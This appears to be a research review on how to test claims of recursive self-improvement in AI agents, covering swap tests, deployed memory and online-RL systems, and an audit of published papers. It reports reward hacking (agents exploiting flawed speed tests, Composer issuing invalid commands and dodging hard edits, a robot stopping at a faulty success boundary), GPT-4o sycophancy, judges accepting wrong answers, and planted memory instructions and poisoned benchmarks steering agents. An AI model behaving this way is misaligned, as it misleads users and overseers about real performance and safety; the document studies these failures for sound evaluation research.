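| Old improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never tried) |
| New improver | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 (observed) |

Gains in the run grow from 0.1 to 0.8, which makes the second improver look much better than the first, although the two are identical. Gains may also shrink while the improver gets better, because an agent near a perfect score has less left to gain. Repeating the run doesn't help if each agent is always paired with the same improver, because the other pairings remain untested.

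In one control, the original agent made every edit. Comparing this control with the full system shows that letting the improver change was useful over the whole run. It doesn't show whether a later improver would do better than an earlier one when editing the same agent, because after a few rounds the control's archive contained different agents from the full system's.

A swap test compares them directly:

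1. The researchers make two copies of one agent.
2. The old improver works on one copy and the new improver on the other, with the same budget.
3. The researchers score the two resulting agents on held-out tasks.
4. They repeat the test, because both the editing and the scoring involve luck.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds that the test problems must be new to the improver as well, because otherwise it may just reuse a repair from an earlier round. The computation used to update the improver needs to be reported separately, since even a small gain may have required a great deal of it.

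### Two swap tests

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a swap test on AIDE², a system from Weco AI. AIDE² has an inner agent, which works on AI research tasks within a fixed dollar budget, and an outer agent, which rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite if it raises the average score on data withheld from the inner agent.

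The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run, although Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive self-improvement. It was a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Over eight days it made 99 proposals and the system accepted seven, raising the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. The engineers' own agent scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The acceptance counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, since the null loop described earlier would accept about four useless changes out of 99.

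The results on new benchmarks are stronger. Under the same limits, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks used for selection. Much of the advantage may come from shorter prompts. The original inner agent put its full history into each prompt, while the final one used a summary. This made typical prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget allows more attempts.

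The final agent also exploited flawed measurements less often. In 38 tests of speeding up code, it raised the measured speed without a matching benefit in real use 32% of the time, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the engineers' agent. The difference between the final agent and the engineers' agent is only three tests. Some of the accepted code does nothing. For example, a rule meant to avoid choosing lucky scores never changed a choice in any held-out run.

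In the swap test, which they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues made the agent from step 47 the outer agent and compared it with the engineers' agent in that role. Each outer agent had three runs of 50 steps, all starting with the same inner agent. The average final score was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. Scores reached roughly their final level after 20 steps with the step-47 agent, compared with 40 with the engineers' agent, which would be a valuable gain if repeatable. With three runs per side, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The loop also used these scores for selection, so even a clear difference would have needed checking on other benchmarks.

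*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. The system it describes can change its own training data, scaffold or weights. For example, it might add a tool to the scaffold, train the model on successful work done with the tool, and then remove the tool. A scheduling layer decides the order of these changes and rewrites the system's policies for diagnosing failures and proposing repairs. Another layer revises the schedule after each complete round.

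Chen, Zhu and Zheng ran a swap test in which the original and updated improvers each worked on a copy of the same released system with the same budget. They report that the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. A claim that the update made the improver better requires this comparison. The target model filled every model-driven role, so the gain did not come from a stronger outside model. The 2.3-point gap is small enough that it needs to recur across repeated runs. The evaluations cover only code and scientific questions with checkable answers, so the result may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

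Showing that improvement speeds up would take more than a repeatable gap. It would take a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats the previous one by a larger margin than before. Chen, Zhu and Zheng would also want to know the total cost, because gains that grow along with spending would not be acceleration.

### Changing the rules of the search

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the procedure for modifying agents editable too. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies agents, in one program that can rewrite both parts. This design allows the meta agent to become better at improving agents, but doesn't show that it has. The paper's transfer experiment moves the task agent and the meta agent together, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not count it as a swap test. If the transferred pair does well, it may be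 because the meta agent started from a better task agent.

Hyperagents has some independent support as a way of producing better agents. Wang and colleagues tested it as one of four methods, and it raised reliability by 1.8 to 6.6 points in all four of their combinations. Coverage rose on the banking tasks but fell on the terminal tasks.

*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) changes a smaller part of the improver, the policy that decides which earlier attempts to build on, how many to run at once and when to stop. Testing such a policy normally requires a long and expensive search. Dream-RSI records the results of past searches and replays them to check what a new policy would have found, without running the searches again. It then uses the best policy in the next real search.

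The replayed score can never fall, because the current policy is always among the candidates. But this guarantee covers only the recorded attempts, and a replay can't show what untried ones would have produced. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared Dream-RSI with a fixed policy in real searches for faster GPU code. On two of four problems, Dream-RSI matched the fixed policy's final performance with 1.79 and 2.43 times fewer attempts. On the other two, its code performed 1.44 and 2.09 times better at a comparable budget.

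Both searches used the same models and judges and began with the same policy, so the experiment gives good evidence that updating the policy was useful. But the searches built up different histories after the first round. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's control, the experiment does not compare an early and a late policy from the same point in a search.

Zheng and colleagues also used Dream-RSI to improve an agent's scaffold, which raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by over 8 points. They did not run a fixed policy for comparison because they estimated that another full search would cost over $100,000. The fixed policy might have found the same improvements.

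### An improver that remembers its edits

An improver may also get better by keeping a record of what it has tried. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of memory to a language model that edits scaffolds. For each edit the improver adopts, the memory stores the problem, the reason for the edit, the tasks the improver predicted the edit would fix, and the result. The agent that does the tasks never reads this memory.

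Yu and colleagues took scaffolds that had already been through one run of editing and continued editing them with a new benchmark or a new model. Some continuations had the memory and others did not, but all started from the same scaffold and had the same number of rounds and candidate edits. This is close to a swap test between improvers that differ only in their memory.

In ten paired runs on coding tasks, the memory raised the final held-out score nine times, by an average of 2.36 points (*p* = 0.003). It also helped in all six tests where the benchmark changed and all four where the model changed, although each comparison rests on a single run. A version that stored only the diagnosed problems had mixed effects when the benchmark changed, so the record of edits and their results seems to provide much of the benefit.

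This is better evidence for a lasting gain in an improver than the AIDE² test, because the paired runs show that the result recurs. Its scope is narrower, though, because the memory describes the history of the same scaffold that the improver is editing and may be less useful with an unrelated agent. Matching the number of rounds and candidates also doesn't account for the computation used to read the whole memory at each step. And a benefit from one set of past experience does not show that more experience would bring larger gains.

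Inherited edits can also lower performance when the model changes. In all four areas of work, scaffolds that had evolved with Claude Opus 5.5 initially scored lower on Gemini 3.8 Flash than the original scaffold did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits, by contrast, helped other models immediately. On office tasks, the inherited scaffold started at 68.4 points and the original at 73.9. Further editing raised the inherited scaffold to 84.8 with the memory but only to 73.4 without it.

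In another experiment, successive Gemini models each inherited the previous model's scaffold and memory. This beat a scaffold evolved from scratch by 3.5 points on Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 1.6 points on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but fell 0.8 points short on Gemini 4 Argon. With one run per model, the loss may be due to chance. A developer who replaces the model would still do well to test a scaffold evolved from scratch alongside the inherited one.

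## What deployed systems show

Some companies sell agents that save notes between sessions, and a few retrain their models on customers' responses. Far more people use these products for real work than take part in any experiment. But the companies choose what to report, and they rarely keep an old version running for comparison.

### Memory in coding agents

GitHub sells several coding agents under the name Copilot. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a memory that these agents share. An agent saves facts that are likely to matter in later tasks. For example, while reviewing a change, it may notice that a version number appears in three files and must be the same in all of them. It saves this rule with a reason and the location of the three lines.

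When a new session starts, the scaffold puts the project's most recent memories into the prompt, with an instruction to check the lines of code each memory cites before relying on it. If the code contradicts a memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent should save it again, which renews its date.

Agents can save memories without approval for each one. Users or their employers opt in, and the project's owners can review and delete what the agents have saved, according to GitHub's announcement of the public preview. Memories expire after 28 days, although a rule that agents confirm every week can presumably last indefinitely. A lesson about 29 February would expire years before anyone needed it again.

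GitHub also ran A/B tests, giving some users agents with memories and others agents without them over the same period. Developers merged (accepted into the project) 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments was 77% with memories and 75% without. GitHub gives no sample sizes but reports *p* < 0.00001 for both results. If all the proposed changes and ratings were independent, each group would need about 900 proposed changes for the first result and about 18,000 rated comments for the second. Those from the same team are not really independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the *p*-values suggest.

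This is close to the removal test described earlier, run on new tasks in ordinary use. It is good evidence that the saved facts help fresh sessions. However, a merge only shows that a developer accepted the code, which may still be incorrect. GitHub also doesn't compare the memory with using the same computation for extra attempts.

The citations protect against some bad memories. When GitHub planted false facts that contradicted the code, its agents consistently caught and corrected them. *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study of Claude Code and Codex summarised in Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, was less reassuring. Malicious instructions planted in the agents' memory files influenced later sessions, although it was hard to trick the agents into writing such instructions themselves. The two results may be compatible, because an agent can check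 a claim about code by reading the code, but it can't check an instruction to send a file somewhere that way.

Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service saves procedures instead of facts. It analyses past runs for successful patterns, wasted effort and missing steps, then writes instructions on when to use an approach and what to check. Shivam reports that Microsoft found an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks. This is a more limited claim than GitHub's because it is based on the company's own evaluations, not customers' work.

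### Training on users' reactions

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a prediction by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains how Cursor turns these reactions into changes to the model's weights. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

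0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The method requires users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

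Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new model would make 79 and, if the 28% increase in acceptance rate is relative, users would accept about 38% of them, or about 30 again. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers who find bad suggestions distracting, but it is a narrower gain than the acceptance rate alone implies.

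Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant regression. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

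The same loop also produced two unwanted behaviours in Composer. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it never wrote. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

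Avoiding hard edits would also tend to raise the share of edits that stay in the code, one of the measures in the A/B test. That share is therefore informative only alongside the number of edits the agent makes. Jackson and colleagues discovered the avoidance by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

### An update that made ChatGPT worse

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

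OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably contributed, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

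Changes that are harmless separately can make a model flattering when combined. In a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 2 points, while user ratings favour the flattering one by 3. Training favours the frank answer until user ratings carry 40% of the weight, where the two preferences balance (2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4). If three changes each shift 15% of the total weight toward what users like, any two leave the model frank, at 30%, but all three make it flattering, at 45%.

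OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its A/B tests used thumbs ratings among other measures, so they partly repeated the judgement that had helped train the model. An independent grader is meant to prevent this overlap. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users who tried it seemed to like it.

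The change was persistent in the sense used here because every new conversation started with the altered weights, whether or not its user had ever rated an answer. Restoring the old version also served as a removal test for the whole update, but it couldn't show how much the ratings contributed because it removed all the other changes too.

### Models that help build their successors

Developers also use current models to build new ones. An instance of Claude that repairs Anthropic's training software does not change its own weights, but its work can affect a later Claude model if people use the repaired software to train it.

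Anthropic gives several measures of this work in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and in its September figures, which Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
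| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April 2026) |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

All of these figures are self-reported. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The scale comes from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, but Anthropic applied it to its own work records. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. People still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust.

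Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Speeding up one part of a job doesn't speed up the rest, which limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If coding took half of a project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of its former time, so it would be only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

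A research result can also fail to carry over to the next model. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computation. People had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method solved that problem well but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which made it less useful for improving Claude itself.

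Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had concluded that an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the wording of the questions and people's poor record at estimating how much AI helps them.

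METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase.

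This falls slightly short of showing that AI has doubled the pace of progress. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.6 times the baseline. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's own estimate about six weeks earlier was a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The baseline also includes some AI use, because Anthropic's staff were already using Claude in 2024 and 2025.

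METR's review is still much better evidence than a count of lines of code, since it covers how quickly the models improved and comes from outside the company. Other researchers can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted much of the report, including what was driving the speedup, to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify.

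### When everything changes at once

Without an A/B test, it is hard to tell why a deployed product improved, because its model, scaffold and users all change together. Composer 2.5 starts from the same open model as Composer 2, so the starting model cannot explain why it is better. But Cursor credits the improvement to more training, harder practice tasks and new learning methods, and nobody outside the company can tell how much, if anything, live use contributed.

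Users of deployed systems adapt too. Anthropic's economic research found that by November 2025, people were again collaborating with Claude more often than handing it whole tasks. Collaboration had risen five percentage points to 52% of conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic had also changed the product during that period, for example by letting Claude create files, so the shift is weak evidence about the model alone.

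Such shifts can even make an improving agent look as if it is getting worse. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and users give it equal numbers of each, so its overall success rate is 70%. A year later it solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, but its users now trust it more and 80% of the tasks they give it are hard. Its overall success rate has fallen to 67%. Reporting success by difficulty, as Anthropic does for its coding sessions, removes part of this problem, as long as "hard" means the same thing in both years.

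A company could learn more by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several months. GitHub's test did something similar for memory, where the old version is the one without the saved facts. For AI research, the equivalent control would be a second team with the same budget that builds the next model without help from the current one. A company racing its competitors has little reason to pay for that.

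## An audit of published claims

A company may have commercial reasons not to test its improvement loop properly or publish the results, but researchers who present a loop in a paper have fewer. The null loop and the argument for swap tests come from *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (October 2026), in which Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how many papers report the tests needed to support their claims.

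### How the audit worked

A search of arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant found 173 records, of which 114 qualified. A paper qualified if its researchers ran a loop that proposes and keeps changes, reported an experiment on the result, and claimed an improvement. Papers whose loops failed stayed in the count. In 90 of the 114, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

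An AI assistant read each paper and proposed answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the test tasks had also been used to choose the final version. It had to cite a passage for each answer. A person who had not seen these answers then answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 papers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers were the assistant's.

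The audit records only what papers report. If a paper doesn't mention a test, that doesn't mean the loop failed it, because the researchers may have run the test without reporting it, or the loop might have passed if they had run it.

### What the papers reported

| Evidence | Studies out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Some testing beyond the tasks that guided the loop | 81 (90%) |
| Tests on tasks unused for any selection | 54 (60%) |
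| Outside tests of intermediate versions | 39 (43%) |
| An equal-budget comparison | 33 (37%) |
| Outside tests of two or more full runs of the loop | 20 (22%) |
| A control with useless or shuffled feedback | 17 (19%) |

The first row includes 27 studies that the second leaves out. In 14 of them, the researchers also used the test tasks to make a choice, such as which saved version to report. Five held out only part of their main result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

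Of the 90 studies, 66 ran the loop once or did not give the number of runs. A single run can't show whether a loop usually works. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the best single-run result of MedForge-RSI, which detects faked medical images, often failed to recur with different random seeds.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 made a comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of them. Only four of the 23 ran a swap test from identical starting points with equal budgets. Another three ran a swap test but did not state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed, and nine made some other comparison.

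The four matched tests support the claim to different degrees. MetaRSI's updated improver won by 2.3 points, and the learned updater in Sivia, a system that learns to draw, also beat its original version. In STOP, a program rewrites the code it uses to improve other programs. The rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In MASS, where one model acts as agent, judge and improver, the newer model did better as an improver. However, the system's scores from model judges rose while its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

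### How reliable the counts are

The AI assistant's first answers matched the settled ones in 81% of the 900 cells checked. When the assistant and the human coder disagreed, the third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. Before the third reader settled these disagreements, Chen, Zhu and Zheng used them to clarify their rules and recoded the affected items in every eligible study, again with AI assistance. A separate human coder also checked the comparisons of improvers, but nobody individually checked the other answers outside the random sample.

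The remaining errors probably make the papers look better tested than they are. Of the 90 studies, 22 were in the human-checked sample, and 10 of those (45%) tested on tasks unused for selection. Of the other 68, 44 (65%) did so according to the AI-assisted coding. If the human-checked rate held for all 90, the total would be about 41 studies instead of 54. But with only 22 studies, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 27% to 65%, so the published figure of 60% could still be right.

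Three of the 22 human-checked studies (14%) tested two or more runs. This count is more reliable, because the assistant and the human coder agreed on this question for 97% of the sampled papers. Finding the number of runs in a paper is probably easier than working out whether a test set influenced any choice.

Searching by label also misses work on the same mechanisms under other names, including STaR and Reflexion. Of the 90 studies, 64 appeared on or after 1 September 2026, so the counts mostly describe about seven weeks of papers. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 20 prominent works that another survey had chosen, 18 of them outside the search. Nine tested on unused tasks, five tested repeated runs and four ran an equal-budget comparison. These works are not a random sample, but they suggest that the gaps are not limited to papers using the label.

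### When the test shares the judge's blind spots

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's second proposition gives the size of the error that remains on new tasks when the final grader shares the judge's bias. Let *b* be the amount by which the judge that guided the loop overrates an agent, and let λ be the share of that bias that the final grader has too. Then, on average,

measured gain − true gain = λ × (*b* of the final agent − *b* of the first agent)

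Suppose the judge overrates confident answers. The loop improves an agent by 3 points but also makes it more confident, which adds 10 points of bias to the judge's score, for a measured gain of 13 points. A final grader with half the judge's bias would measure a gain of 8, even on new test tasks, and only a grader with none of it (λ = 0) would measure the true gain of 3. The formula assumes that the grader's other errors average out to zero for every agent the loop might select.

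Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-play training on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote several answers to each school mathematics question and judged them without an answer key. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to new questions, up from 72%, but accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%.

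Using a judge from a different company reduced the shared bias but did not remove it. After training, Meta's Llama accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and Google's Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76%. Based on the acceptance rates in that run, a gain of about 20 points would have been measured with the model's own judge, 12 with Gemma and 5 with Llama, although the true gain was about zero. These gains correspond to a λ in the formula of roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama.

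Requiring all three judges to agree didn't solve the problem either. When Zhou trained the model on rewards from such a panel, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A control that rewarded answers matching the answer key showed no similar rise, which suggests that the judges' rewards caused the increase.

The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the programs' real success rate can also grow without training. When a judge chose the best of 16 programs, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

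Zhou largely fixed the mathematics judge by making it write its own answer before using the one it was judging. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt told it to recompute the result. The fix requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it made the smallest judge slightly worse in the programming test. With the fix, the reward reflected correctness more closely, but the model did not become more accurate.

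These figures come from a setup in which Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. This left an unusual amount of room for the judge's acceptance rate to exceed accuracy, because that gap can be no larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after self-play was only about 9 points.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop in which a coding agent looks at camera images of a robot's failures and proposes new code or asks for another model. Before the loop kept a change, the change had to succeed in replays of earlier runs, in side-by-side trials on new scenes and on a task held back from the loop. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, changes kept passing these tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

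One fault was in the check for whether the robot had reached an object. It counted reaching the surface of an imaginary sphere as success, so the agent learned to stop exactly at that surface. Testing on new scenes could not expose the fault as long as the same check scored them. For every skill change the loop accepted, people made about two repairs to the surrounding software, which included the judge. Better feedback helped. After people fixed the judge so that it reported when no camera could see the target, the agent asked for a model to choose viewpoints and built a skill for looking around.

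A score that counts only completed tasks can also miss harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents with a poisoned benchmark. Some tasks led the meta agent to add a standing instruction to skip checking websites' security certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

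Of the 114 eligible studies, 24 report gains during development that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. For example, a coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine improved by 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, on the tasks that guided it, but its gains on two held-out benchmarks were real but much smaller, at 10.0 and 13.3 points. Most of the studies don't report both kinds of score in a form that would reveal a difference, so the 24 cases can't be treated as a failure rate.

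### Matching evidence to claims

Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose a reporting standard in which each claim needs different evidence. The last column shows how many studies reported the main item counted for each claim, out of either all 90 studies or only those making the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better | Old and new agents tested on tasks unused for selection, with an independent grader and the same test budget | A higher score from the judge that guided the loop | 54 of 90 |
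| Gains build up over rounds | Outside tests of several versions, at rounds chosen in advance | An outside test of the last version only | 27 of 45 |
| The loop works repeatedly | Outside tests of two or more full runs, with the spread of results | Repeated tests of one final agent | 20 of 90 |
| The improver is better | A swap test with equal budgets and outside tests of the resulting agents | A better final agent, or an improver that can edit itself | 4 of 26 |
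| Improvement speeds up | A series of swap tests with growing gains, and the total cost | Development scores that rise faster and faster | Not counted |

A paper needs evidence only for the claims it makes. If its authors say only that the final agent is better, they don't need a swap test. If they credit the gain to the loop, they also need an equal-budget comparison.

Two successful runs are the minimum for the third row, but they don't show that a loop is reliable. A loop that works half the time succeeds twice in a row 25% of the time. Under the standard, authors should therefore state what they are estimating, such as the average gain or the chance of any gain, and how precise the estimate is.

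Authors should also report human repairs and any changes to the judge. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own judge, scoring rules or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for checking the changes. If a system's own judge helps grade the final result, authors following the standard should report the score with and without that judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents and their judges together, shows why both scores are needed. Without its own judge on the grading panel, its proof-writing program scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 for a human-designed version.

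### A stricter rule for accepting changes

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that limits false improvements while the loop is running, before any results are reported. A false improvement is a change that the loop accepts even though it makes the agent no better on average.

Choosing the luckiest of many scores inflates the result, as in the null loop, and so does reusing the same test tasks. If the improver learns that a candidate failed task 12, it can write the answer into the next candidate, which will then score higher without being better at anything else. Ordinary corrections for running many tests don't account for this, because they assume that nobody designed the candidates around the test tasks.

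Each round of REUSE has four steps:

1. The improver proposes up to *K* changes, using separate development tasks and the record of earlier decisions.
2. The software runs each candidate and the current agent on the same hidden test tasks. It counts the tasks that only one of them solves.
3. It calculates how often a candidate no better than the current agent would win at least that many of those tasks by luck. A candidate passes if this probability is below a threshold.
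4. If several pass, the one with the largest measured gain replaces the current agent. The improver learns only which candidate won, or that none did.

The last step makes the correction possible. With eight candidates, each round has nine possible outcomes, so two rounds have only 81 possible histories. For any one history, the improver would propose the same candidates whatever the hidden tasks were, so an ordinary test of those candidates is valid. REUSE divides a total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise in any history. In round *t*, after *p* accepted changes, each comparison gets

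δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an accepted change. With α = 5%, every accepted change in the entire run is a real improvement with at least 95% probability.

REUSE allocates part of δ to the test and the rest to a lower bound for the size of the gain. With an even split and eight candidates, the significance threshold in the first round is about 0.0008. If a candidate and the current agent differ on 20 tasks, the candidate would pass an ordinary 5% test by winning 15 of them, but REUSE requires 18.

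By round 100, after three accepted changes, the threshold has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the gain needed to pass grows much more slowly than the threshold shrinks. With 2,000 test tasks, 10% of which the two agents handle differently, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points to 6.0. With 10,000 tasks, it rises from 1.2 to 2.7.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that predicts which type of forest covers a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 30 times. They checked every accepted change on 50,000 further examples that no rule had used. The table gives results with 2,000 test examples.

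| Rule for accepting a change | Final gain | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in all 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring candidate, if it beats the current program | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Each candidate must pass a 5% test | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% split equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

Accepting the best score led to many false improvements, but the final program was equally good, so the mistakes did little harm here. REUSE's advantage was a shorter and more trustworthy list of changes. The equal split probably did worse because its threshold was about 25 times stricter than REUSE's in the first round, when large gains were still available. With 10,000 test examples, the equal split's final gain was 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

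The equal split produced no false improvements either, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction for past decisions was necessary. The experiment also covers only one prediction task, and Sun and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule on coding agents or on training a model's weights.

The guarantee requires the hidden tasks to be a random sample of the work the agent will do. It also concerns the agent's average score, so its usefulness depends on the grader. If the grader had been Zhou's self-play judge, REUSE could have correctly certified a higher acceptance rate for a model that was no more accurate.
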